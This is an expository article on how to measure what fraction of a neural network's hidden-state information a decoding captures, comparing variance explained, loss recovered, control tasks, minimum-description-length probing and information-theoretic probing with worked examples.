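# Measuring how completely a decoding captures the information in a neural network's hidden state

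## What does it mean to say that a hidden state has been partly decoded?

A hidden state is a list of numbers that a neural network computes on the way from its input to its output. Interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside such networks, try to turn these lists into something a person can use, such as a label or a paragraph of text. They nearly always succeed only in part. There are several ways to measure how much they succeed, and these can give very different results for the same state.

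Most of this work concerns language models. A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. After "He saw a carrot and had to grab", a good model gives a high probability to "it". To generate text, the model picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it and predicts again.

Nearly all current language models are transformers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes them in terms of a "residual stream". Each token starts as a vector, its embedding. Every layer reads from the vector through a linear map, computes something, and adds the result back in. The residual stream is the running total of the embedding and every layer's output so far. After the last layer, a final matrix, the unembedding, converts this total into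 a score for each token in the vocabulary, and these scores determine the next-token probabilities. Within the layers, attention heads copy information from one token's stream to another's, so the vector at the word "it" can carry information about the carrot or the whole passage.

A hidden state, $h$ for short, is the value of this stream at one layer and one token position. It has hundreds of entries in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. The single entries mean little by themselves. As Elhage and colleagues point out, one could rotate the whole space, adjust the model's matrices to match, and leave the model's behaviour exactly as it was. So there is no point in asking what entry number 417 stands for, and some kind of decoding has to come first. (An unlucky clash of names: the *residual* of a decoding is the part of $h$ that the decoding fails to rebuild. It has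 nothing to do with the residual stream.)

### Probes, dictionaries and text

The oldest kind of decoding is a probe, a small model that researchers train to predict one known property from $h$. For example, given the state at a verb, a probe might output "plural subject, 90%". A probe decodes only the property its builder chose.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a large dictionary of directions, called features, without needing such a question in advance. It rewrites each state as a sum of a few features, each scaled by its strength. Someone then has to work out what each feature stands for, usually by looking at the texts on which it is strongest.

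The newest kind of decoding produces prose. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of models in which one describes a state in words and the other tries to rebuild the state from that description alone. They gave Claude Opus 4.6, a language model from Anthropic, the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it", and decoded the state at the line break. The description repeatedly mentioned a rabbit, although the model had not yet written the second line, which ended in "rabbit".

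### Bits, nats and three kinds of entropy

Most of the measures borrow their units from Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*. His basic quantity is entropy, the average uncertainty about an outcome whose probabilities $p_i$ are known:

$$H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

With base-2 logarithms, entropy is measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in one toss of a fair coin. If the next word is "rabbit" with probability 1/2, "habit" with 1/4 and "carrot" with 1/4, the entropy is ½·1 + ¼·2 + ¼·2 = 1.5 bits.

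Cross-entropy is the average of $-\log_2 q_i$ when the outcomes follow $p$ but the predictions come from another distribution $q$, so $H(p,q) = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 q_i$. If the true probabilities of "rabbit", "habit" and "carrot" are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, a model that predicts 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2 has a cross-entropy of ½·2 + ¼·2 + ¼·1 = 1.75 bits per word. Training a language model minimises this quantity, and "loss" below means cross-entropy on the next token.

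The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the cross-entropy minus the entropy, which is the extra loss from predicting with $q$ when $p$ is right. In the example it is 1.75 − 1.5 = 0.25 bits.

Information is measured in nats when the logarithms are natural instead of base-2. One nat is about 1.44 bits, so the 1.5 bits above are 1.04 nats. Machine-learning code mostly uses nats, and readers comparing figures across papers need to check the unit.

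Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable, such as a hidden state $X$, reduces uncertainty about another, such as a property $Y$. It is $I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y|X)$, where the conditional entropy $H(Y|X)$ is the average uncertainty about $Y$ that remains once $X$ is known. If a singular-or-plural label has 1 bit of entropy and knowing the state leaves 0.2 bits of uncertainty, the mutual information is 0.8 bits.

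### A percentage of what?

"This state is 70% decoded" is a fraction without a denominator. Scores of this sort nearly all have the same shape. Pick an error that is large for someone who has no information about $h$, and see how much of it the decoding removes:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{error with no decoding} - \text{error with this decoding}}{\text{error with no decoding} - \text{error with a perfect decoding}}$$

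Everything then depends on the choice of error, and three choices are in common use.

For **information about a named property**, the error is the uncertainty that remains about a label. If the label for grammatical number carries 1 bit and a probe leaves 0.2 bits of uncertainty, the probe has captured 80% of the information about grammatical number. Codelength (the bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the states) and usable information (the drop in prediction loss for a stated family of readers) are both measures of this kind. A decoding can score 100% on grammatical number and capture nothing else in $h$. The score also depends on the denominator. If the state contains only 0.9 bits of information about a 1-bit label, a decoding that passes on all of it scores 90% measured against the label and 100% measured against the state. Only the first denominator, the label's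 total information, is easy to get.

**The geometry of the vector.** The decoding must produce a reconstruction $\hat h$ of the hidden state $h$, and the error is the squared distance between them. Comparing this error with the error from always guessing the average state, which counts as "no decoding", gives the fraction of variance explained. This measure doesn't need a list of properties, but it weights errors equally in every direction.

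Researchers can also measure the effect on the model's output by replacing $h$ with $\hat h$ and running the later layers. The error is then the added loss or the KL divergence from the original output. Deleting the state entirely also adds loss, and the usual score, called loss recovered, is the fraction of that added loss that the reconstruction avoids.

A made-up state with two entries shows how these differ. The first entry is +10 or −10 and the second is +1 or −1, with each sign set by an independent, fair coin toss. The later layers don't use the first entry, and the second determines whether the next word is "rabbit" or "mouse". Two decodings of this state each give a different entry correctly and set the remaining one to its average of zero.

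| The decoding reports | Variance explained | Loss recovered | Share of the state's 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| only the large entry | 99% | 0% | 50% |
| only the small entry | 1% | 100% | 50% |

The total variance is 100 + 1 = 101, so the shares are about 99% and 1%. Real states are far less lopsided than this, but the definitions allow it.

### Why not count all the information in the vector?

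The measure in the last column of the table works in the example because each entry has only two possible values, but it fails for real-valued entries. It seems neutral because it treats large and small entries alike and does not depend on anyone's list of properties.

Shannon noted that a continuously varying quantity takes infinitely many binary digits to specify exactly. Suppose one entry of $h$ is 0.7314159... and the later layers respond only to the first two or three decimals. Each further decimal still adds about 3.3 bits to the information needed to specify $h$, yet those decimals could store a novel without changing any prediction. If we measure completeness as the fraction of all these bits that a description captures, every finite description captures 0% of the state.

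In the late 2010s, several groups tried to track the mutual information between a network's input and its hidden layers during training. *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues, 2018) showed that in a deterministic network with smooth, strictly increasing activation functions, the true value does not change during training. For continuous inputs it is infinite. For a finite dataset it equals the entropy of the dataset, whatever the weights are (barring coincidences of probability zero), because different inputs produce different vectors. In one of the paper's examples, with 4,096 equally likely inputs, the mutual information is 12 bits (8.3 nats) throughout training, so a freshly initialised layer scores the same as one that has learned the task.

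The earlier studies saw the number change because they sorted each neuron's output into bins before counting, so the result depended heavily on bin size. *Information Bottleneck* (2021) shows that the estimate for a layer of $d$ neurons with $m$ bins each is at most $d \log m$, which for ten neurons is 10 bits with two bins per neuron and 50 bits with thirty-two. If the bins are wider than the gaps between clusters of states, most points fall into one bin and the estimate drops to nearly zero, as a review, *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* (2020), illustrates. The review calls the whole exercise "problematic, if not futile" for deterministic networks. *Information Plane Analysis for Dropout Neural Networks* (2023) explains that such estimates mostly give a geometric picture, and that the choice of estimator determines which one. The bit count therefore depends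 on geometry through the bin width, although it had seemed independent of geometry.

Computers store numbers with finite precision, so a hidden state has a finite capacity that can serve as the denominator. In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) calculate that a vector of 2,048 numbers at 16 bits each holds 32,768 bits, enough in principle for about 1,931 tokens from a vocabulary of 128,256. They then tested how much of this capacity a language model can use. For each of many passages, they froze the model and optimised a single input vector until the model, starting from that vector, reproduced the passage. With Llama-3.2-1B, whose vectors have this size, the best vectors lowered the cross-entropy of passages from books by about 2,120 bits on average, or 6.5% of the nominal capacity.

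Their own measure of utilisation counts correctly predicted tokens instead of bits. By this measure, the same vectors gain about 426 tokens out of 1,931, or 22%. This is more than three times the percentage in bits, because a token of ordinary prose carries far fewer bits than the theoretical maximum. The fraction therefore depends on the unit, even when the capacity is finite and agreed.

These vectors also came from a search for the most information a vector could hold, and the experiment fed them in at the input. An ordinary hidden state in the middle of a model is a by-product of next-token prediction. The experiment does not measure how much information such a state holds or how much of it later layers use, though it does suggest that 32,768 is a poor estimate.

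Goldfeld and colleagues trained small classifiers on images of handwritten numerals, adding random noise to every hidden neuron. The networks made 50 errors on average without noise, 50 and 51 with noise of standard deviation 0.05 and 0.1, 86 at 0.2, and about 2,200 at 0.5. Noise at the 0.1 level wipes out the low-order digits of each neuron's value, and the classifiers did about as well without those digits. Because the networks were trained with the noise, this shows that the task can be done without the low-order digits, but not that an ordinary network ignores them. Noise also makes the mutual information finite, since it blurs nearby states together, but the value then depends on how much noise the experimenter adds.

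Shannon had already noted that, in practice, a continuous signal only needs to be transmitted within some tolerance, so one must first say how bad it is to receive $y$ when the sender meant $x$. He wrote this as a function $\rho(x,y)$, a sort of distance, and showed that under mild assumptions any reasonable standard of fidelity is an average of such a function. The three denominators fit this scheme quite closely, with squared distance, divergence in the model's output, and loss on a named label each serving as $\rho$. Choosing between them means deciding which mistakes matter, and that decision is necessary however carefully one counts bits.

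### Completeness, brevity and truth

All of the scores so far measure completeness, or how much of something a decoding captures. A perfectly complete decoding can still be worthless. For example, an exact copy of a hidden state's 2,048 numbers scores 100% on variance explained and on loss recovered, and it keeps every property that anyone could read from the original, but a person who looks at it learns nothing.

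What the copy lacks in the first place is brevity, and brevity has a price that one can calculate. *Agent Memory as Rate-Limited Filtering* (2026), a study of how much a language-model agent must store, *Agent Memory as Rate-Limited Filtering* (2026)

 puts the ceiling at about 17 bits per token for a vocabulary of 150,000. A description of a hundred tokens can therefore hold at most some 1,700 bits, about 5% of the 32,768 in the vector above. Ordinary prose stays well below the ceiling, since the ceiling assumes that every token is equally likely at every point, and Shannon estimated that the structure of English already fixes about half of what people write. None of this is a reason for despair. If only a few hundred bits of a state matter to what the model does next, a paragraph has room for all of them.

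A text with few tokens is not necessarily easy to read, though. *Agent Memory as Rate-Limited Filtering* distinguishes the size of the content in bits from its length in tokens and from how hard it is to read. The content in its benchmark, 110 to 281 bits, would fit into 7 to 17 tokens at full capacity, but a string packed that tightly would look like noise to a person. Text decodings could also be unreadable, because the training objective of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues does not require the text to be readable, or even meaningfully related to the state. To maintain both properties, they rely on how they initialise the two models and on a penalty for drifting away from ordinary language.

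Bits do not measure whether a decoding is true. A probe for singular and plural that always gives the wrong answer has zero accuracy, yet the mutual information between its output and the right answer is the full 1 bit, because anyone who knows about the fault can flip the label. It is more common for a decoding to be true but capture little information. For example, "this text is in English" may be true of a passage but capture almost nothing of the hidden state.

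Prose decodings mix true and false claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report descriptions that make verifiably false claims about the input. If the input is a passage about a historical dynasty, for example, the description might get the theme right but name a king whom the passage never mentions. A good score for the reconstruction as a whole does not mean that every sentence in the description is true.

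It also matters whether a claim is meant to describe the input or the hidden state. Anyone can check a claim about the input by reading the input. A claim about the state is harder to check, because a model could in principle represent a king who isn't in the text, and a description that mentioned him would then be wrong about the passage but right about the state. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concede that they have no ground truth for claims about what a model believes, such as whether it suspects that it is being tested. They instead check whether such claims appear more often on inputs that should raise the suspicion, and less often after they rewrite those inputs to look more realistic.

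## How many bits does it take to read a known property from a state?

The obvious way to score a probe is to train it on some labelled states and measure its accuracy on others. The probe is itself a small model that learns from labels, so it may learn the task without relying much on the states. If a part-of-speech probe gets 97% of the words right, that accuracy alone doesn't show that the states contain the parts of speech.

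A probe can usually identify a word from its hidden state. A large probe with plenty of training data can therefore memorise each word's part of speech, for example that "carrot" is a noun and "grab" is a verb, and use the state only to identify the word. More generally, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, point out that if the states preserve the whole input, a flexible enough probe can learn any task from them. The probe will then score well regardless of what the language model has learned.

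### Random labels as a control

To address this, Hewitt and Liang also train the same kind of probe on a control task, in which the labels are random. For parts of speech, they gave each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags, drawn at random with the frequencies of the real tags. Each word keeps its tag in every sentence, so "the" might always be tagged as a plural noun. No language model has learned these assignments, so a probe can get them right only by memorising each word's tag. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

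They tested this on ELMo, a 2018 language model with recurrent rather than transformer layers. A linear probe, which only takes weighted sums of a state's entries, predicted 97.2% of the real tags and 71.2% of the random ones correctly, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small neural network with 1,000 hidden units, scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The MLP was 0.1 points more accurate on the real tags, but it did nearly as well on the random ones. On a harder task, linking each word to the word it depends on grammatically, the MLP did slightly better on the control task than on the real one.

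Most of the MLP's capacity was unnecessary. With 10 hidden units instead of 1,000, it still predicted 97.2% of the real tags correctly, while its accuracy on the random ones fell to 80.6%. Dropout, which switches off random units during training and was then the most popular way to limit a probe, hardly helped.

Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. The linear probe was a little more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but clearly more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to find in the first layer, which is closer to the input, and that probes there rely on it more.

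*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the underlying assumption that a state cannot contain random labels, so any success in predicting them must come from the probe. Its own probe, which prompts the language model, scored 74.48% on a part-of-speech control task, only 19.80 points below its score on the real task. By selectivity, this was the worst probe in the comparison, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The objection seems right to me in substance, because a random tag is a function of the word, and the state contains the word. If the word is easy to read from a state, the control task is easier too, so control accuracy reflects the state as well as the probe.

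With selectivity, researchers also have to tune the probe by hand until its accuracy on real labels differs from its accuracy on random ones. For a large MLP, the two kinds of labels differ in how much the probe must learn before it succeeds, which accuracy doesn't measure.

### Sending the labels to someone who has the states

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure in bits how hard it is to read a property from a state. They imagine a sender who has $n$ hidden states $x_1, \dots, x_n$ with their labels $y_1, \dots, y_n$, and a receiver who has only the states. The sender must transmit the labels exactly, in as few bits as possible, and needs fewer bits when the labels are easier to predict from the states.

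Without any use of the states, a label with $K$ possible values takes $\log_2 K$ bits, so the whole set takes $n \log_2 K$ bits. This is the uniform code. If both sides already had the same trained probe, the sender could do better by giving short codes to the labels that the probe expects. A label to which the probe gives probability 1/2 costs 1 bit, and one to which it gives 1/1,000 costs about 10. The total is the probe's cross-entropy summed over the dataset:

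$$-\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log_2 p(y_i \mid x_i)$$

But the receiver doesn't have the trained probe, and a probe that has memorised the labels contains them in its weights. Sending the probe without counting its bits would send those labels uncounted too. The codelength therefore has to account for the probe, and Voita and Titov use two methods to do this.

The **online code**, also known as the prequential code, never sends the probe at all:

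1. Both sides agree on the probe's architecture, its random seed, its training procedure and a series of cut-off points $t_1 < t_2 < \dots < t_S = n$.
2. The sender transmits the first $t_1$ labels with the uniform code.
3. Both sides train a probe on those labels. They have the same data and the same seed, so they get the same probe.
4. The sender uses this probe's probabilities to encode the next block, and the receiver uses them to decode it.
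5. Both sides train a new probe on everything sent so far, and they repeat the last two steps until the labels run out.

The total is

$$L_{\text{online}} = t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \; \sum_{j=t_i+1}^{t_{i+1}} \log_2 p_{\theta_i}(y_j \mid x_j)$$

where $\theta_i$ stands for the weights of the probe trained on the first $t_i$ labels. In practice nobody transmits anything. Researchers train the probe on larger and larger parts of the dataset, measure its loss on the next part each time, and add up the losses.

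Suppose there are 1,000 labels in four classes, so that the uniform code takes 2,000 bits, and the sender uses blocks of 100, 300 and 600. Two kinds of hidden state, A and B, give these costs:

| Block | Probe trained on | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 labels | nothing (uniform code) | 100 × 2 = 200 bits | 100 × 2 = 200 bits |
| 300 labels | the first 100 | 300 × 1.0 = 300 bits | 300 × 1.8 = 540 bits |
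| 600 labels | the first 400 | 600 × 0.5 = 300 bits | 600 × 0.5 = 300 bits |
| Total | | 800 bits | 1,040 bits |

Compression is the uniform codelength divided by the achieved codelength, which gives 2,000/800 = 2.5 for state A and 2,000/1,040 ≈ 1.9 for state B. A conventional probe trained on 400 labels has the same loss on both states. A compresses better because its structure, unlike B's, is already visible after 100 labels.

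Voita and Titov also split the total into a share for the labels and a share for the probe. The labels' share is the loss of a probe trained on the full dataset, and the probe's share is the rest. If that final probe also needs 0.5 bits per label, the labels take 500 bits in both cases, which leaves 300 bits for the probe on A and 540 on B.

The sender always encodes the first block of labels with the uniform code, which limits the possible compression. In the example, compression could not exceed tenfold even if the states revealed every label. The uniform code is also inefficient when some labels are much more common than others, so label frequencies alone can produce some compression. If one of the four classes made up 70% of the labels and the others 10% each, a sender who ignored the states and knew only these frequencies would need about 1,360 bits, a compression of nearly 1.5.

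The **variational code** sends the probe explicitly. The crude version states every weight to some fixed precision and then sends the labels, which is wasteful because most weights in a neural network don't need to be exact. So the sender describes each weight by a distribution instead of a single value. Both sides start from a prior distribution $\alpha$ over the weights, training produces a narrower distribution $\beta$, and the codelength is

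$$L_{\text{var}} = \mathbb{E}_{w \sim \beta}\,[C(w)] + \mathrm{KL}(\beta \,\|\, \alpha)$$

Here $C(w)$ is the number of bits needed to encode the labels when the probe has weights $w$, so the first term is the expected loss on the labels. The second term, the KL divergence between the two distributions, is the number of bits needed to encode the probe's weights. Suppose a weight's prior is a bell curve around zero with standard deviation 1. If training narrows this to a standard deviation of 0.1 around zero, the weight takes about 2.6 bits. Narrowing it to 0.001 takes about 9.2 bits, and leaving the distribution unchanged takes none. Training minimises the sum of the two terms, so it makes a weight more precise only when this saves more bits on the labels than it adds for the probe.

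Compared with a code that uses only the label frequencies, either code saves on average no more bits per label than the mutual information between state and label. It usually saves less, because learning to use that information takes extra bits.

### Codelengths for real and random tags

Voita and Titov reran Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech experiment on ELMo with an MLP of two hidden layers, using about 950,000 labelled words. The first cut-off was at 0.1% of the dataset, and each of the ten later cut-offs roughly doubled the amount of data, up to 100%. A uniform code for these labels takes about 5,100 kilobits. Layer 0 is the word embedding, which the model computes before using any context.

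| Layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Online code, real tags | Online code, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 kbit | 302 kbit |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 kbit | 515 kbit |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 kbit | 717 kbit |

At layer 0, the probe is more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones. This makes sense because a random tag depends only on the word, while the real tag of a word like "saw" depends on the sentence. But the random tags take almost twice as many bits to encode, because the probe has to learn them one word at a time. At higher layers, they take more than five times as many. The variational code gives similar results, with 85 kilobits for the real tags at layer 1 and 470 for the random ones.

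The variational method also removes hidden units that save fewer bits than they take to describe. Starting from two hidden layers of 1,000 units each, the probe for real tags at layer 1 shrank to 55 and 35 units, and the one for random tags to 272 and 260. Hewitt and Liang had found by hand that a small probe was enough for the real task, whereas the variational method determines the size during training.

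Even random tags compress about seventeenfold at layer 0, because each word keeps the same tag every time it appears. A large compression therefore doesn't by itself show that a state contains grammar, and codelengths need a control as much as accuracies do.

Voita and Titov emphasise the stability of their measure. At layer 0, accuracy was higher for the random tags in eight of ten probe settings, while the codelength was shorter for the real tags in all ten. Accuracy also ranked layers 1 and 2 differently depending on the random seed (97.48% and 97.31% with one seed, 97.38% and 97.48% with another), whereas the codelengths for the two layers were clearly different. The codelengths are less stable than the rankings they produce. At layer 1, the online code for the real tags ranged only from 87 to 96 kilobits over the ten settings, but for the random tags it ranged from 477 to 790, because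 small probes are poor at memorising. The code for the random tags was therefore about five to nine times as long as the code for the real ones, depending on the probe.

The same paper compares ELMo with a version in which random matrices replace all the weights above the embeddings. On part-of-speech tagging, now with a larger dataset and 48 tags, probes reached 95.7% accuracy on the first layer of the random network and 97.8% on that of the trained one. The gap is larger in online code length, which is 294 kilobits for the random network and 192 for the trained one. The embeddings alone take 462 kilobits, so the random network still achieves well over half of the trained network's saving. It randomly mixes each word with its neighbours, and a probe can use the result.

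The code is sometimes longer for the trained network than for the random one. For coreference, where the probe must decide whether two phrases refer to the same thing, the variational code at layer 2 is 56.8 kilobits for the trained network and 54.3 for the random one. The online code reverses the order, with 55 kilobits for the trained network and 65 for the random one. The two codes mostly agree, but a difference of a few percent in one of them is weak evidence.

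### From scrubbed classifiers to chains of thought

In the next two years, others used codelength mainly as a check on accuracy. In *Adversarial Scrubbing of Demographic Information for Text Classification*, Basu Roy Chowdhury, Ghosh and colleagues (2021) trained text classifiers to discard information about people's gender, race or age, and counted a higher codelength for those labels as success. In *SocioProbe*, Lauscher, Bianchi and colleagues (2022) tested how well language models' states reveal the gender and age of a text's author. They used both ordinary probes and the online code with Voita and Titov's cut-off points, and found generally consistent trends across models.

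Sun, Atanasova and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models*, applied the online code to explanations instead of hidden states. A language model answers a question either from memory or from a passage in its prompt, and an explanation method scores each token by its importance to the answer. Sun and colleagues give a probe the five highest scores in the passage and measure how many bits it takes to transmit which source the model used. In their formula, the probe learns from each label before predicting the next, so there are no blocks to choose. They divide the total by the number of labels to make datasets of different sizes easier to compare.

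They report codelength alongside normalised mutual information, the share of the label's entropy that the scores remove, because they consider mutual information prone to overfitting. When the passage contradicted the model's memory, the best method removed about 19.8% of the uncertainty about the label in half of the pairings of model and dataset. This method masks one token at a time and records the change in the answer's score. Two widely used methods, based on gradients and on attention weights, removed about 9%. Codelength and mutual information showed similar trends.

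Researchers also still use control tasks, which they design around the shortcut a probe might take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) studies hidden states from the written-out reasoning, or chain of thought, of LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Its probes predict whether patching one of these states into another run will succeed. Patching succeeds more often with states from early positions in the chain than with states from late ones, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One control therefore gives all states at a position the same random label, which a probe can learn only from position. Another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. To score higher on the real labels than on the shuffled ones, a probe must distinguish successful states from failed ones at the same position.

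All 50 probes at the main layers had a higher AUROC than the shuffled control, by an average of 0.284 for LLaMA and 0.263 for Qwen. AUROC is the chance that a probe ranks a random success above a random failure, and guessing gives 0.5.

*Refit the Probe* (2026) shuffles whole sequences of labels between inputs, in toy tasks such as tracking whether a count is odd or even. Accuracy on the shuffled labels was between 49.8% and 50.2% for this task, where guessing gives 50%, while the real probes reached at least 99.97%. This is a weaker test of the probe than Hewitt and Liang's. Their random tags follow a rule that a probe can memorise and apply to new sentences, whereas shuffled labels follow no rule, so even a very powerful probe should fail on new inputs. The result makes it unlikely that the real probes succeeded through position alone, but it doesn't measure how much they could have memorised.

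A survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), still recommends selectivity as the check on high probe accuracy, and takes a high value to mean that the representation genuinely encodes the property. Hewitt and Liang's own results are a reason for some caution. When they put untrained recurrent layers on top of ELMo's word embeddings, a linear probe still had a selectivity of 20.6 points, so a probe can be selective for information that the layers it reads have not learned to represent.

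### The answer depends on how many labels there are

Codelength replaces one arbitrary choice, the size of the probe, with others that are easier to overlook, such as how the labels are divided into blocks. If the sender in the worked example had used two blocks, of 400 and 600 labels, instead of three, the first block would take 800 bits and the second 300, for a total of 1,100 bits for either state. The difference between A and B would vanish because it arises within the first 400 labels, which the sender would now transmit entirely with the uniform code.

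Compression also depends on the size of the dataset. With only the first 400 labels, it is 1.6 for A and 1.1 for B. With 10,000 labels, and the loss steady at 0.5 bits per label, it is about 3.8 and 3.6. A's code is 240 bits shorter in both cases, but that difference has less effect on the compression ratio as the dataset grows.

The ranking of two states can even flip. *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors* (Whitney, Song and colleagues, 2020) plots a probe's loss against the number of labels it has trained on. Accuracy or loss on a test set is the height of this curve at one point, and the online codelength is the area under it up to $n$ labels. If the curves for two states cross, which state has the smaller area can depend on $n$.

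They give an example in which the ranking of two representations must change as the dataset grows. Each input is a string of $d$ random bits, and its label is 1 if an odd number of the bits in a fixed, secret set of positions are 1. One representation is a copy of the label that is sometimes wrong, and the other is the raw string. Suppose the copy is wrong 10% of the time and $d$ is 1,000. A probe can use the noisy copy almost at once, but encoding each label still takes about 0.47 bits, however many labels the probe has seen. With the raw string, each label takes one bit until the probe has seen about 1,000 labels. A probe that can solve linear equations can then work out the secret positions and needs no more bits. The noisy copy has the shorter code until there are about 2,100 labels, after which the raw string does. The raw string always determines the label completely, so on a small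 dataset the codelength is shorter for the representation with less information about the label.

Whitney and colleagues then found such a reversal when reading parts of speech from ELMo. With 461 labelled words, the codelength was shortest for layer 0, the bare word embeddings (885 nats, against 1,009 for layer 1 and 1,018 for layer 2). With 474,838 labelled words, layer 1 had the shortest codelength, at about 52,600 nats, and layer 0 had the longest, at 92,400. Anyone with only a few hundred labels would have concluded that layer 0 was the best layer for this task.

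Their alternative, surplus description length, requires the researcher to say in advance what loss counts as good enough. With $\varepsilon$ for this target and $L(i)$ for the expected loss after training on $i$ labels,

$$\text{SDL}(\varepsilon) = \sum_{i=1}^{\infty} \max\big(0,\; L(i) - \varepsilon\big)$$

The method counts only the bits above the target. With a target of 0.5 bits in the worked example, the first block contributes 100 × 1.5 = 150 bits for either state. The second adds 300 × 0.5 = 150 for A and 300 × 1.3 = 390 for B, for totals of 300 and 540. Further labels add nothing, so the totals are the same for a dataset of 1,000 labels or a million. If the labels run out before the probe reaches the target, the method reports only a lower bound, as it did for every ELMo layer at 461 words. With the larger dataset and a target of 0.1, layer 1 needed about 2,800 nats and layer 2 about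 7,100, while layer 0 did not reach the target.

Surplus description length removes the dependence on dataset size but requires choosing a target loss. If the target is below what any probe can achieve, the sum is infinite. If it is too lenient, improvement beyond it doesn't count, so a state from which a probe eventually predicts the label perfectly can score worse than one from which a probe reaches the target quickly and then stops improving. That ranking makes sense for building a classifier from few labels, but it doesn't show which state contains more of the property. Surplus description length is better read as the number of bits needed to extract a stated amount of the property.

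The older measures also have some merit. Whitney and colleagues concede that choosing by validation accuracy may be reasonable if the dataset will never grow. The online code could be defended on similar grounds when every state in a comparison uses the same labels and the same blocks, provided that nobody applies the ranking to a different amount of data.

Whitney and colleagues also acknowledge that their measure depends on the choice of probe. They suggest combining several, and *Evaluating Representations with Readout Model Switching* does this with the online code. A simple probe tends to predict best after a few labels and a more complex one after many, so the code switches between them as the data grows. This gives a shorter code than using one probe throughout. The researcher no longer has to pick a single probe but still has to choose the candidates.

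### Properties that nobody labelled

Every number in this section is measured against a set of labels. Voita and Titov used seven such sets for ELMo, from parts of speech to semantic relations, and the online compression at layer 1 ranged from about 3 to 59. These figures can't be added to get a total for the state, because each is relative to a different uniform code and the properties overlap. For example, if a state contains the grammatical number of the subject and of the verb, and the two always agree, then two probes can each save one bit per sentence even though the state holds only one bit about both properties together.

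The bigger gap is that this method misses any property not on the list. In the couplet from the previous section, researchers could have trained a probe to read the word "rabbit" from Claude's state at the line break, and computed its codelength to the bit. But they would first have had to suspect that the state contained a planned rhyme, and then label a few thousand couplets with the upcoming rhyme word.

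## Does the score measure the state or the reader?

Control tasks and codelengths both penalize a probe for being large or needing many labels. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) argue that this is a mistake, and that researchers who want to know how much information a state holds about a property should use the best probe they can build, however complex.

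They start from the mutual information between a property $Y$ and a state $h$. Nobody can compute this directly, because nobody knows the true probability of each label given each state, but any probe $q$ provides a lower bound:

$$I(Y;h) \ge H(Y) - H_q(Y|h)$$

Here $H_q(Y|h)$ is the probe's cross-entropy. Suppose a label has 1 bit of entropy, and the cross-entropy is 0.4 bits for a linear probe and 0.2 bits for a large network. The state then holds at least 0.8 bits of information about the label, and the linear probe gives a looser lower bound of 0.6 bits. Hewitt and Liang asked whether an accurate probe shows that the state encodes the property or only that the probe has learned the task. Pimentel and colleagues call this a false dichotomy, since a probe can't learn to predict the label from the state unless the state carries information about it.

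### A state holds no more than the text

This definition has an awkward consequence. The data processing inequality, a basic theorem of information theory, states that for any function $c$,

$$I(Y;c(X)) \le I(Y;X)$$

Processing $X$ can lose information about $Y$ but can never add any. A language model computes its states from a text $S$, so the states hold no more information about syntax than the text does. They also hold no less, provided that different texts always produce different states. In that case there is an inverse function that maps the states back to the text, and applying the inequality twice gives

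$$I(Y;S) \ge I(Y;h(S)) \ge I(Y;h^{-1}(h(S))) = I(Y;S)$$

where $h(S)$ stands for the states at all positions of the text. The two ends are equal, so everything between them is equal too. The states contain exactly as much information about syntax as the text, and one knows this before training a single probe.

Pimentel and colleagues therefore compare the state with a reduced version of itself. A control function $c$ discards part of the state on purpose, for example by replacing it with a fixed vector for the word at that position, which removes the context. The gain is the information lost in this step:

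$$G = I(Y;h) - I(Y;c(h))$$

They estimated it as the difference in loss between two probes, one trained on the states and one on the reduced version. The states came from running multilingual BERT, a transformer that reads a sentence in both directions, on texts in eleven languages. For each estimate, they trained 50 networks of varying size and kept the one with the lowest validation loss.

In English, part-of-speech tags have 3.61 bits of entropy. The best probe on BERT's states left 0.23 bits of uncertainty, and the best probe on fastText vectors, which are the same for a word in every context, left 0.39. BERT's gain over fastText is 0.16 bits, or 4.4% of the entropy. For grammatical relations between words, where context should matter more, the largest gain was 12%, also in English.

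With perfect probes, the gain would equal the information the sentence provides about the tag beyond what the word alone provides. This amount is a property of the language, so it would be the same for every model that gives different inputs different representations. Pimentel and colleagues draw this conclusion themselves, and doubt whether probing in this sense can reveal anything about representations.

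In theory the gain can't be negative, but their estimate for part-of-speech tags was positive in only five of the eleven languages, and in Turkish it was −0.13 bits. A second control used one vector per word, learned from the labelled data alone. A fastText vector is a function of the word, so it can't contain more information than the word's identity, but the fastText probe had a lower loss than the second control's probe in all eleven languages.

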